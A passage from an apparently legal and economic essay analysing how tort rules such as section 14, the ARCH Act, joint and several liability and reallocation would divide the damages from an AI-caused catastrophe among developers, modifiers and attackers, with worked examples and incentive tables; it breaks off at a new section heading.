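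Ray was a defendant, which an anonymous attacker would not be. Tennessee had dealt with an absent wrongdoer four years earlier in *Turner v. Jordan*, where a psychiatrist discharged a patient he had diagnosed as dangerous and the patient attacked a nurse. The court held the psychiatrist responsible for all the damages and did not let the jury compare his fault with the patient's. *Limbaugh* may no longer be good law, because a 2013 Tennessee statute limits joint and several liability to a few kinds of case. *Turner* is less vulnerable to the statute because it leaves the absent wrongdoer out when fault is divided, instead of making two defendants jointly liable.

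Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in a 1997 case about a shooting in a store's parking lot. It held that careless defendants could not reduce their liability by blaming a criminal whose act was a foreseeable result of their carelessness. Florida normally lets a defendant blame a nonparty, but someone who carelessly releases a model might not be able to blame an attacker who uses it.

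Indiana refuses to apply section 14. A lower appeals court had adopted the section in *Santelli* (Indiana Courts, 2012), but the state's Supreme Court held that the Comparative Fault Act ruled it out. The Act defines fault to include intentional wrongs and requires juries to consider nonparties. It also abolishes joint and several liability and bars contribution. The justices thought it would be incongruous to make the motel owner pay for Pryor's crime without letting him recover from Pryor. They cited decisions under similar statutes in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota. A right to recover money from an anonymous attacker would be worthless, but Indiana's statute would still prevent a court from making the releaser pay the attacker's share.

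Even in a state that accepts section 14, the rule may not cover a releaser. A motel has a relationship with its guests, and a psychiatrist has one with the patient, but a releaser usually has none with the attacker or the victims, so it could argue that it never had a duty to protect anyone. The closest precedent the Indiana justices mentioned is a 1990 decision about a gun dealer whose customer committed murder. An Indiana court rejected the dealer's argument that the murder relieved him of liability, because the state restricted gun sales to prevent exactly that kind of crime. If a state required developers to build lasting safeguards into any model they released, victims of a worm could similarly argue that the attack did not relieve the releaser of liability, because the requirement was meant to prevent such attacks.

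The modifier's share is harder to recover because Section 14 transfers only an intentional wrongdoer's share. The attacker meant to do damage, but the modifier may have removed the refusals out of curiosity or dislike of restrictions. That would be careless, perhaps reckless, but probably not an intentional tort. In the opening example, a releaser in a state with several liability would owe its own 20 percent and the attacker's 50 percent, but the victims would not recover the modifier's 30 percent.

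### What the ARCH Act does with the modifier's share

A legislature could close that gap by making the releaser liable for everything. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state lawmakers, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). It would classify developing and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous, as the law already does with blasting, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. It applies only when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

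Liability falls on the "chain of development", meaning the frontier developers whose work contributed to the harm. The chain includes any developer that built the base model, substantially enhanced it or released its weights, but not a contributor too remote to be a proximate cause. A frontier developer must have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and must develop or control a frontier model. A hobbyist altering a downloaded copy would use far less computing than that, so the modifier is outside the chain.

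Everyone in the chain is jointly and severally liable. Suppose one frontier developer trains the base model, and a second improves it and publishes the weights. An anonymous person then modifies the model, and an attacker uses it to cause $100 of harm. The victims can collect the full $100 from either company. If a court later decides that the first developer made a quarter of the two companies' causal contribution, that developer bears $25 and the second bears $75. Neither can deduct anything for the modifier or the attacker, because the bill allows contribution only between responsible developers. The companies could still sue the modifier under ordinary law if anyone identified the modifier.

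The contribution clause considers how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities and deployment helped cause the harm, and how close the developer's actions were to the injury. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, it does not consider what each developer knew about the model's risks. So a base developer that warned its partner not to publish the weights might get no credit for the warning, unless the court treated it as evidence of which company caused the release.

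A separate clause makes a developer that publishes model weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after the release. The foreseeability condition allows the argument about intervening causes again, because a developer could say that a particular alteration was unforeseeable. The general liability clause has neither this condition nor the time limit. If courts treated the weights clause as the only rule for open releases, a company that published its model would be better protected than one that kept it on its own servers. The drafters probably did not intend that, and they could prevent it with one sentence stating that the clause adds to the general rule. They should also define "high-capability AI model", which this clause uses in place of "frontier AI model".

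A small releaser may also close within five years. If a startup closed soon after publishing its weights, Delaware's three-year limit would prevent victims from suing it for much of that period.

The bill then exempts almost everyone downstream, provided that no developer in the chain controls them. Companies that deploy, host, resell or build on a model owe nothing under the bill, nor do cloud providers, ordinary users or universities. A developer cannot use a contract to make any of them reimburse it. Other laws still apply to them, so victims could sue a host for carelessness, but they would have to prove that the host was careless.

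For a loss large enough to qualify, scaled down to $100, the possible results are:

| Treatment of the modifier and the attacker | Releaser owes | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|
| Their acts are a superseding cause | $0 | $100 |
| Nonparties, with several liability | $20 | $80 |
| Section 14, if only the attacker's wrong was intentional | $70 | $30 |
| ARCH Act, releaser can pay | $100 | $0 |
| ARCH Act, the only developer in the chain is unreachable | $100, none collectible | $100 |

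The last row shows the bill's main weakness. If Moonshot were the only developer in the chain and had no assets that victims could seize, they would have nobody else to collect from under joint and several liability. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, post a bond or appoint a local agent. The product liability bill would at least let victims sue an American company that had deployed or hosted the altered model, if they could prove the model was defective. Each bill preserves claims under other laws, so a state could pass both.

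The definition of the chain also includes the developer of a base model from which another model was distilled, meaning trained on the base model's outputs. If a Chinese laboratory had distilled its model from an American one, victims could argue that the American developer owed the whole loss, even if its terms of service had prohibited distillation. The American developer would reply that its contribution was too remote, and a court might well agree.

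### Testing the 10^26 threshold

The drafters put the figure of 10^26 in brackets so that legislators could change it, and it already looks too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing than that. The total covers later training as well as the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

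The text of the ARCH Act applies its threshold to the developer and defines a frontier model only by what the model can do. A company that has ever completed one run above 10^26 is therefore covered for all its frontier models, including those that took far less computing. Kaplan wrote only that "most" Claude models were below the threshold, so Anthropic may well be covered. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, instead applies the threshold to the model, which would leave most of the year's Claude models uncovered.

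A company that has never completed such a run is not covered, however dangerous its models are, and this may exclude some important developers of open-weight models. Moonshot reported that its 2025 model Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the initial training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. A later Kimi model would need more than thirty times as many to cross the threshold. As developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, the threshold will exclude more of the models that could cause a catastrophe.

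Victims would also have to prove how large the training run was. Published weights show how many parameters a model has but not how long its developer trained it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the major laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers.

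A tenfold cut would bring in more companies, but by the same estimate it would still have missed Kimi K2. The drafters could instead copy their own product liability bill, which covers anyone who has completed a run above 10^26 or who develops or controls a frontier model. That would cover a capable open-weight developer whatever its computing budget. But it would also make the hobbyist and the small startup liable for the entire catastrophe, because each controls an altered copy of a frontier model. Legislators could avoid this by covering any company that trains a frontier model from scratch, plus anyone whose alterations exceed a much lower computing limit.

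### Objections from defenders of open release

Defenders of open release object first that a releaser cannot control what happens to a model after release. A company that sells access to its model can watch for abuse, strengthen the safeguards and cut off a customer. A releaser can do none of this for copies already downloaded, so holding it liable for years of strangers' conduct seems unfair. But the releaser knew it would lose control when it published the weights, which is a reason to test beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards and what the model could then do. The objection is much stronger when a modifier has added a dangerous ability that no reasonable test would have predicted, so the ARCH Act's foreseeability condition is worth keeping.

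A releaser might also argue that the attacker would have used another model. The Port Authority made a similar argument in *Nash*, offering to show that the bombers would have carried out a comparable attack even if it had secured the garage. The appeals court held that a hypothetical attack at another time or place was no defense to a claim about the actual attack. If releasers could use this argument, each could point to the others and none would be liable.

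The same facts are more persuasive as evidence that the release was reasonable. If several equally capable models were already available to download, one more may have added very little danger. A jury deciding whether the company was careless could consider that, but under the ARCH Act it would be irrelevant.

The most serious objection to strict liability is that the releaser of an open model would pay for all the catastrophic harm while other people enjoyed most of the benefits. Researchers, small businesses and the people who defend computer networks can all use the model, and the releaser may earn almost nothing from it. In *Ray v. Alad*, the California court expected the new owner of the ladder business to pass the cost of liability on to customers, but a free release has no customers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers partly because it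 gives more weight to benefits that go to the rest of society.

The Future of Life Institute replies that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the laboratories have access to the evidence. This is a good argument about closed models but a weaker one about open models, because the victims' experts can download and test the same weights. They would still need a court order to see the laboratories' internal warnings.

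A legislature that accepts the argument about benefits could require proof that the release was careless. It could then extend section 14 so that a careless releaser owed the shares of everyone it should have guarded against, including careless modifiers. On the opening figures, the releaser would owe the full $100, as under the ARCH Act, but only if the release was careless. If it was not, victims could claim only against the modifier and the attacker, whom they could not find.

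## One catastrophe computed under each rule

Suppose a worm causes $100 billion of damage. Investigators establish that an AI model wrote it, but they can't tell which one. There are five possible sources:

- A, a solvent American developer, has a 35 percent share.
- B, another solvent American developer, has 20 percent.
- C, a defunct developer, has 10 percent. Its bankruptcy estate can pay $1 billion, or 10 cents on the dollar.
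- D, a Chinese laboratory that American victims cannot reach, has 25 percent.
- E, the anonymous people who altered open-weight models, has 10 percent.

These shares are assumptions. A real court would have to estimate them, and the evidence about D and E would be especially poor. The victims are blameless, and A and B can at first pay whatever they owe.

The calculations below use the same percentages for market share and share of fault, so any difference in the results comes from the rule. No court would apply all of these rules to one case. For instance, California's and New York's market-share decisions require several liability when nobody can identify the product that caused the harm.

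### What A and B pay

Under several liability, A pays $35 billion, B pays $20 billion and C's estate pays $1 billion. The victims do not recover the other $9 billion of C's share, D's $25 billion or E's $10 billion, a total of $44 billion.

Full reallocation divides that $44 billion between A and B in the ratio 35 to 20, so A takes on another $28 billion and B another $16 billion. With their own shares added, A pays $63 billion and B pays $36 billion, and the victims recover everything.

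A might argue that the court should divide each missing share among all four of the other sources, including those that cannot pay, and treat the portions assigned to those sources as lost. C and E would then be assigned $6.7 billion of D's share. If the court treated the other missing amounts the same way, A would pay about $54 billion, B would pay about $31 billion, and the victims would lose about $14 billion. Susan Eiler, a defendant in *Gregor v. Clark* (1997), proposed this method to the Minnesota Court of Appeals. That court rejected it because Minnesota's statute reallocates "any uncollectible amount", which includes an amount that an earlier round assigned to someone who cannot pay. If the division is repeated until nothing is left over, A again pays $63 billion and B pays $36 billion.

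Under joint and several liability, the victims can sue A alone and collect $100 billion. If each of the others owes contribution only up to its own share, A recovers $20 billion from B, $1 billion from C's estate and nothing from D or E, so it bears $79 billion. If the victims sue B alone, B recovers $35 billion from A and $1 billion from the estate, and bears $64 billion. Zavos, in an article on insolvent defendants in California, argues that all the remaining parties should bear an insolvent defendant's share in proportion to their fault. Under that rule, B would owe A $36 billion instead of $20 billion, and A would bear $63 billion even if the victims had sued it alone.

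Some states have divided contribution equally among defendants regardless of fault. Under the *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act* (1955), which many states adopted at least in part, three liable defendants each have a one-third share. If the court held A, B and C liable and the victims collected from B, B would recover $33.3 billion from A and $1 billion from C's estate. A would bear less than its own 35 percent, and B would bear $65.7 billion.

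To apply California's ordinary rule, suppose $80 billion of the loss is economic and $20 billion is noneconomic. The victims can collect the whole $80 billion from A, which recovers $16 billion from B and $0.8 billion from the estate. A also owes $7 billion of the noneconomic loss, so it bears $70.2 billion. The victims are left with $8.8 billion in uncompensated losses, all of it noneconomic.

If a defendant is jointly liable only when its share of the fault exceeds 50 percent, the result is the same as under several liability, because the largest share is A's 35 percent. Under the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud*, Minnesota's reallocation clause would not help the victims either. If the court left D and E off the verdict form and the jury kept the other three shares in the same ratio, A's share would rise to 35/65, or 54 percent, and A would be liable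 for the whole $100 billion.

Washington's method depends on what the parties can prove. If they prove the shares of A, C and D, which total 70 percent, but not those of B or E, then E is assigned no share, because it is beyond the court's reach and nobody has proved how large its share is. B is the only one left without a proved share, so it is assigned the remaining 30 percent and pays $30 billion. The victims go uncompensated for $34 billion, made up of $9 billion unpaid by C and $25 billion unpaid by D.

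B's poor records have cost it $10 billion, but proof of D's share has saved it much more. Without that proof, B would be liable for 55 percent and the victims would lose only $9 billion. A would have owed less if it had proved nothing about itself. If only C's and D's shares were proved, A and B would split the other 65 percent equally and owe $32.5 billion each, which is less than A's true share. B would then have a reason to prove A's share. The Washington Supreme Court seems to have thought one defendant could prove another's share, since its discussion of settlements in *George* refers to a plaintiff or another defendant establishing a company's share.

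The amounts in this table are in billions of dollars:

| Rule | A bears | B bears | C's estate pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 35 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| Full reallocation | 63 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint and several, A sued alone | 79 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint and several, B sued alone | 35 | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint for economic loss only, victims collect from A | 70.2 | 20 | 1 | 8.8 |
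| Joint only above 50 percent fault | 35 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| Washington, B's and E's shares unproved | 35 | 30 | 1 | 34 |

*Where Is the Principle of Fairness in Joint and Several Liability* (Brewer 1985) presents reallocation as a compromise between plaintiffs and defendants, but it is a compromise only when the victim was partly to blame. The worm's victims were not, so A and B together pay $99 billion under reallocation, the same total as under joint and several liability, and only the split between them changes.

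### When a share counts as uncollectible

The table assumes that a court can immediately declare all the missing shares uncollectible. The Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Hosley v. Pittsburgh Corning Corp* (1987) suggests that getting such a declaration could take years. A jury had awarded $350,000 to Patrick Hosley, an asbestos victim, and put 25 percent of the fault on Johns-Manville, which was in bankruptcy and no longer part of the case. Pittsburgh Corning, which was 10 percent at fault, asked the trial judge to declare Johns-Manville's $87,500 share uncollectible. The judge refused, and the appeals court agreed that the request was premature because no judgment yet bound Johns-Manville and a company reorganizing in bankruptcy might still pay.

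By that reasoning, a court could not reallocate D's $25 billion until someone had obtained a judgment against D. It might never be able to reallocate E's $10 billion, because nobody knows whom to sue. If A had already paid the victims in full, it would bear the part of those shares that B should cover. The question of whether a judgment must come first arose again in *Staab*, but the Minnesota Supreme Court decided the case on another ground. A legislature could settle the question by letting courts reallocate a share after a diligent but unsuccessful effort to identify the wrongdoer or collect from it.

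Reallocating too early causes a smaller problem. If the court reallocated all $10 billion of C's share and the victims then collected $1 billion from the estate, they would receive $101 billion, which is $1 billion too much. RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011), partly funded by asbestos defendants and insurers, describes a similar risk in asbestos cases, where some plaintiffs could in effect recover once in court and again from a bankrupt company's trust. The court can prevent the overpayment by crediting A and B with whatever the estate later pays.

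Settling with some defendants can also reduce how much of a reallocated share the plaintiff recovers. Hosley had settled with six other companies that were together 58 percent at fault. Minnesota's Supreme Court had held that releasing a company also released it from its part of any reallocated share. Hosley stood to lose those companies' parts as well as the part that fell on him for his own 7 percent of the fault, which together came to almost $76,000 of Johns-Manville's $87,500.

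If the worm's victims settled with B for $20 billion, which looks like full payment of its share, they would give up the $16 billion that reallocation would have added and recover $84 billion in all. If they settled before trial, they would also be guessing at B's percentage. *Loss Allocation and Reallocation in Minnesota* (Van Dyck, 1987) describes a plaintiff who accepted $20,000 from a defendant whose share turned out to be $320,000.

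### How reallocation can create the next insolvency

Now suppose B has only $25 billion available for the victims. It could pay its own $20 billion share and stay in business, but reallocation raises its debt to $36 billion. B pays $25 billion and fails. The court moves the unpaid $11 billion to A, which now owes $74 billion instead of $63 billion.

If A has only $60 billion, it goes bankrupt too, although it could have paid its own $35 billion share with $25 billion to spare. No solvent developer remains to cover the last $14 billion, so the victims bear that loss. They are still $30 billion better off than under several liability, but both American developers would have stayed solvent if each had owed only its own share. Joint and several liability leads to the same result, because the victims can pursue A and B until both run out of money.

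Under reallocation, A owes $100 billion minus whatever everyone else can pay. A's bill therefore rises each time another party can't pay, even though its responsibility is still 35 percent. Claims Journal (2004) reported the same effect in the asbestos bankruptcies.

The victims might not get A's full $60 billion. Suppose A's assets are worth $60 billion in total and it also owes suppliers $20 billion in unsecured debt. Under several liability, A's debts total $55 billion, so it can pay everyone in full. Under reallocation, they total $94 billion, so each creditor receives about 64 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $47 billion from A and lose about $27 billion overall. The suppliers lose about $7 billion, which could bankrupt some of them.

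A developer can also get into financial trouble before any court enters judgment, because its investors and lenders can do this arithmetic themselves. The economist Michelle White, writing for the Cato Institute (2003), reports that Halliburton's shares fell 42.5 percent in one day in December 2001, when investors feared its asbestos liabilities. Its bonds also fell sharply. The investors were reacting to Halliburton's whole exposure, so the fall does not measure the effect of other companies' bankruptcies. But a developer that could have paid $74 billion over ten years might fail because nobody would lend to it in the first year.

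A cap can limit how much reallocation adds to a solvent defendant's share, but victims bear the shortfall. In *Gregor*, only Eiler and one other defendant could pay, and each was 6 percent at fault. Under reallocation alone, each would have owed half of the $390,000 award. At the time, Minnesota capped the liability of defendants with 15 percent of the fault or less at four times their own share, so each owed 24 percent and the plaintiff could not recover the remaining 52 percent. The state has since dropped that cap.

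A and B would need a much lower cap. At one and a quarter times their shares, A would pay $43.75 billion and B $25 billion, and both could afford it. The victims would lose $30.25 billion, less than under several liability but more than twice what they lose when reallocation bankrupts both companies. A legislature choosing the multiple in advance could not know how much money the surviving developers would have.

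### If investigators trace the worm

Suppose A proves from its logs that its model did not write the worm, but nobody can tell which of the other models did. Under full reallocation, B now owes $99 billion, everything except the $1 billion from C's estate, although the chance that B's model was responsible has risen only from 20 percent to 31 percent (20/65). Under several liability, B would owe $20 billion if the court kept the original percentages and $30.8 billion if it rescaled them.

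Suppose instead that investigators trace the worm to E's alteration of D's weights. A and B owe nothing under any of these rules. Reallocation divides a missing share only among liable parties, and A's and B's models had no part in this harm. New York's market-share rule would not make them liable either, because investigators have identified the product.

D and E are now responsible for the entire loss. If a jury kept their shares in the ratio 25 to 10, D would owe $71.4 billion and E $28.6 billion. Joint and several liability would make each liable for the full $100 billion. The victims could collect from neither, so they would recover nothing under any rule in the table.

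The victims are therefore much better off if the source stays unknown. Under reallocation, tracing the worm saves A $63 billion and B $36 billion, so both have good reason to pay for a thorough investigation. The victims have reason to dispute its findings, because a successful trace would take them from full recovery to none.

A solvent company that had distributed the altered model could change that result. The product clause in the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages* would reallocate the uncollectible shares only among those in the altered model's chain of manufacture and distribution, so A and B would still owe nothing. But if a court treated the model as a product and a jury put 5 percent of the fault on an American distributor, the clause, read literally, would make that distributor owe all $100 billion.

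## How the rule changes what developers do

The rule for missing shares can influence developers long before any court applies it. When deciding how much to spend on safety or whether to release a model, a developer can estimate what a catastrophe would cost it.

Let *m* be the developer's own share of responsibility, *L* the loss, and *S* the combined shares of everyone who can pay. The developer pays *mL* under several liability and *mL/S* under reallocation. If those who can pay account for 55 percent of the responsibility, *S* is 0.55 and each of them pays about 1.82 times its own share. A developer with a 35 percent share pays about 64 percent of the loss. (In the large example it paid $63 billion of $100 billion, slightly less, because a bankruptcy estate contributed $1 billion.)

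### Paying for a rival's risk

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that some AI model causes a $100 billion catastrophe and nobody can tell which model did it. The average loss is $1 billion a year. Developer A's model accounts for 35 percent of the danger and developer B's for 20 percent. The other 45 percent comes from models whose developers cannot or will not pay. Liability is strict, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

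Under several liability, A pays an average of $350 million a year, which equals the average annual harm its own model does. Under reallocation, A pays $636 million. The extra $286 million is for harm done by other developers' models, which A can't make safer by changing its own.

Suppose A can halve the risk from its own model. That would prevent $175 million of harm a year, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. How much A itself would save depends on the rule and on how courts measure shares.

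| How courts measure shares | Rule | A pays before | A pays after | A saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | Several liability | $350 million | $175 million | $175 million |
| By risk | Reallocation | $636 million | $385 million | $251 million |
| By sales | Several liability | $350 million | $289 million | $61 million |
| By sales | Reallocation | $636 million | $525 million | $111 million |

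If courts measure shares by risk, several liability gives A the right incentive to take care. Reallocation makes that incentive too strong, because $76 million of what A saves is a cost that moves to B. If courts measure shares by sales, A's share stays at 35 percent however safe its model becomes, so both rules reward care too little, though reallocation comes closer to the right amount.

Reallocation also comes closer to the right incentive when the model is known and A is one of several companies that shaped it. If A could have prevented the whole catastrophe, it should gain a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents, but it gains 35 cents under several liability and 64 cents under reallocation.

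The rule's effect on whether developers release a model is easier to predict. Suppose A expects its model to earn $500 million a year before liability. A would release the model under several liability but not under reallocation, even though the model's earnings exceed the harm it does. If A withdrew, B would cover all the missing developers' risk, and B's average bill would rise from $364 million to $650 million a year, which might lead B to withdraw too.

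If A stays in the market, it will try to pass the cost on to its customers. With 100 million paying customers, it would need to charge each one $3.50 more a year under several liability and $6.36 more under reallocation. The extra $2.86 is unrelated to how dangerous A's model is, and some customers may switch to a cheaper model from a developer that pays nothing. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) point out in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* that liability can cause accidents if it raises the price of products that reduce risk, such as medicines and safety equipment. A model that finds security flaws before attackers do would be such a product.

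These effects are weaker if victims have to prove negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care then owes nothing under either rule. Reallocation raises only the penalty for negligence. It could still affect the decision to release a model if negligence law covers that decision. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law covers only precautions, so a developer is not negligent for releasing a model whose dangers nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as negligent, as they have with drugs too harmful for anyone to use.

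### Developers with less money than they could owe

So far, A and B have been able to pay whatever they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when an injurer can't. In its model, the injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. An accident always causes the same loss, *L*, and victims cannot affect the risk. The injurer's assets, *y*, are less than *L*.

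Society does best when an injurer minimizes *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the average loss. But under strict liability, an injurer that cares only about its average costs, and whose assets *y* are less than the loss *L*, minimizes *x + p(x)y*, because it cannot lose more than it has. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Such injurers take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often.

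A hypothetical from Ramakrishnan shows how large the gap can be for an AI developer. The developer has $5 billion and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns show the cost of each program plus the average loss, first for the developer and then for society.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total | Society's total |
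|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would choose the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Shavell found that negligence works better because a careful injurer avoids liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would adopt it, since its $50 million cost is less than the $60 million the developer would otherwise expect to lose.

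On these figures, the threat of damages under negligence would not by itself persuade the developer to adopt the comprehensive program, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give it a significant incentive to do so. The program costs $200 million, and the developer expects to lose only $100 million with no safeguards at all. Regulation or concern for its reputation might still persuade it to adopt the program.

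Reallocation does not solve this problem, because a developer pays the smaller of *mL/S* and its assets. In the large example, reallocation raised B's debt from $20 billion to $36 billion, but if B has $25 billion in assets, it would lose only $5 billion more. A startup with $2 billion in assets and the same share would lose all $2 billion with or without reallocation, so it would take the same care.

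Reallocation could also make B less willing to insure. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000 in assets, bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Under several liability, B could afford its whole debt, so all of its premium would protect its own money. Under reallocation, almost a third of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses beyond B's assets. But insurance has mixed effects on care. In the model, an insurer that can observe care charges careless customers more, so those who buy full coverage take the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe care, coverage gives customers less reason to be careful.

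### When care limits the size of the loss

In Shavell's model, a larger liability never makes a developer less careful, because care changes only the chance of an accident. The result can differ when care also affects how much damage an accident does. *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1990) studies this case, and *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) summarizes the results.

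In the model, two firms, Row and Column, dump waste in the same landfill. Each ton does more damage than the last. The firms are strictly liable, the victim sues both in one case, nobody settles, and each firm's share of the liability depends on how much it dumped. Each firm has a fixed amount of money that it cannot hide or give away.

If both firms can pay in full, joint and several liability and several liability lead them to dump the same amount, which is still too much. But suppose Row has no money. It ignores the damage and dumps as much as it likes. Column's behavior then depends on how much money it has:

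- With very little money, Column also ignores the damage under either rule.
- With a moderate amount, it limits its dumping under several liability. Under joint and several liability it would owe so much that it does better to act as if it were insolvent too.
- With plenty of money, it limits its dumping under both rules, and joint and several liability leads it closer to the best response to Row's dumping.

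Kornhauser and Revesz call the middle case a "domino" effect and conclude that neither rule is always better. They note that the effect disappears in a model by Alison Watts, in which one firm's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's. They assume that it does, which seems closer to an AI catastrophe, since reallocation would make the surviving developers liable for one another's unpaid shares.

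In an AI version of the problem, two developers are equally responsible for a model, and one of them has no money. Each year the model has a 1 percent chance of releasing a worm. The worm would do $100 billion of damage, but a containment system would limit that to $40 billion. The system therefore prevents an average of $600 million of harm a year. How much the other developer would save in liability by using the system depends on that developer's assets and on the rule.

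| Its assets | Saving under several liability | Saving under reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $300 million | $600 million |

Under reallocation, the developer with $40 billion loses everything whether the worm does $40 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to install the system. If the system costs $150 million a year, this developer installs it only under several liability. If the system costs $400 million a year, the developer with $100 billion installs it only under reallocation.

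A legislature therefore needs to know how much money the developers have and which kind of safety measure matters most. Reallocation is more likely to improve safety if developers have a lot of money relative to the probable loss, or if the main task is to prevent a disaster from starting. Several liability may work better when a developer of moderate size could still limit the damage.

### Accidental deaths after states limited joint liability

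Theory can support either rule, so evidence from real accidents would help. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) examines what happened when American states limited the rule, usually by adopting a fault threshold, commonly 50 percent.

The researchers used every death certificate filed in the United States from 1981 to 2004. Most of the reforms took effect between 1985 and 1992, at different times in different states, so the researchers could compare how death rates changed in states that had adopted a reform and in states that had not. They allowed for differences in income, age, alcohol use and other conditions, and for a separate long-term trend in each state. They analyzed car accidents and drug overdoses separately, because many other laws affect car accidents and overdoses rarely lead to lawsuits.

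Other accidental deaths, such as those from falls, drownings and fires, fell by 2.8 percent after a state limited joint liability, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 1 to 5 percent. The estimate rose to 3.4 percent when the researchers allowed for other changes in tort law. Making the change in every state would have prevented roughly 1,400 to 1,700 deaths a year.

Several checks support the result. The reforms had no clear effect on deaths from car accidents or overdoses, and death rates did not start to fall in the two years before a reform. The effect grew with time, reaching 4.6 percent for reforms more than five years old. Death rates fell mainly among children under six and people aged 65 or over, and barely changed among adults of working age. This suggests that people such as landlords became more careful, while employers did not.

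The result may seem surprising, because the reforms reduced what wealthy defendants owed. Carvell and colleagues attribute it to the reforms' effect on the other people involved. Victims who can collect everything from a hospital may have little reason to pursue the surgeon. Once the hospital owes only its own share, victims have to pursue the surgeon too, and the hospital has reason to prove the surgeon was at fault. The surgeon then becomes more careful. Even someone with no money may have to give evidence and appear in court.

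In their model, whether this happens depends on how the two parties' precautions work together. If either party alone could prevent most of the harm, as when a contractor can catch a subcontractor's mistakes, several liability leads both to take too little care. If both must be careful, as with mechanics maintaining the same airplane, it can lead them to take too much care. Several liability works best when each party's carelessness adds a separate harm.

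An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect of these reforms on accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues, who did find an effect, attribute the difference mainly to treating overdoses separately and allowing for state trends. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (2017) describes a later study by Iizuka that used hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Consistent with Carvell and colleagues, it found fewer preventable complications after states limited joint liability. No study of AI developers appears to exist.

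The death-rate study is good evidence that joint and several liability can make people less careful when victims would otherwise have to sue them. In AI, this finding applies best to companies that adapt or deploy models. They are numerous, American courts can reach many of them, and under joint and several liability they may expect the developer to pay. The finding applies much less to the few very large firms that develop the leading models, because victims of a catastrophe would sue all of them under any rule. Limiting joint liability also cannot make an anonymous attacker, or a foreign laboratory that ignores American courts, more careful. If the missing shares belong to defendants like these, the benefit Carvell and colleagues found would largely disappear, while victims would still lose the money.

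### Competition from Chinese laboratories

The strongest economic objection to reallocation is that it handicaps the laboratories American courts can reach. In the example with annual risks, A pays $636 million a year, while a Chinese laboratory with no American assets pays nothing. The handicap can also grow as the Chinese laboratory succeeds. If its share of the danger rises from 25 to 45 percent at B's expense, A has to cover part of B's former share as well. A's bill stays the same if the increase comes at the expense of other developers that cannot pay.

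Opponents of AI liability often make a broader version of this argument. An opinion article in the conservative news site The Daily Signal says China's AI teams "aren't operating with a target on their back" and calls for a legal shield for developers. The free-market think tank R Street Institute warns that lawsuits will force companies to withdraw products or settle weak claims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work Part II* argues that innovative industries have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet services.

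These are arguments against liability in general, so they apply to several liability too. A would pay $350 million more than its unreachable rival even if it owed only its own share. Reallocation adds another $286 million, or $2.86 a year for each of A's 100 million customers. A price increase that small would probably not lead many people to switch to a Chinese model. The increase would be ten times larger if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent, and investors might demand further compensation for the risk of bankruptcy.

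The handicap also depends on where a company does business and keeps its assets, not on its nationality. A Chinese laboratory that sells to Americans and has enough money in the United States would pay its own share and part of the missing shares, just as A does. An American developer that sells only in China would normally face Chinese law for harm there. Still, the AI LEAD Act's proposed rule, which can make a deployer owe an absent developer's share, would reduce the handicap without leaving victims unpaid. The price of using a foreign model would then reflect more of its danger.

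### Thin capital, dissolution and moving abroad

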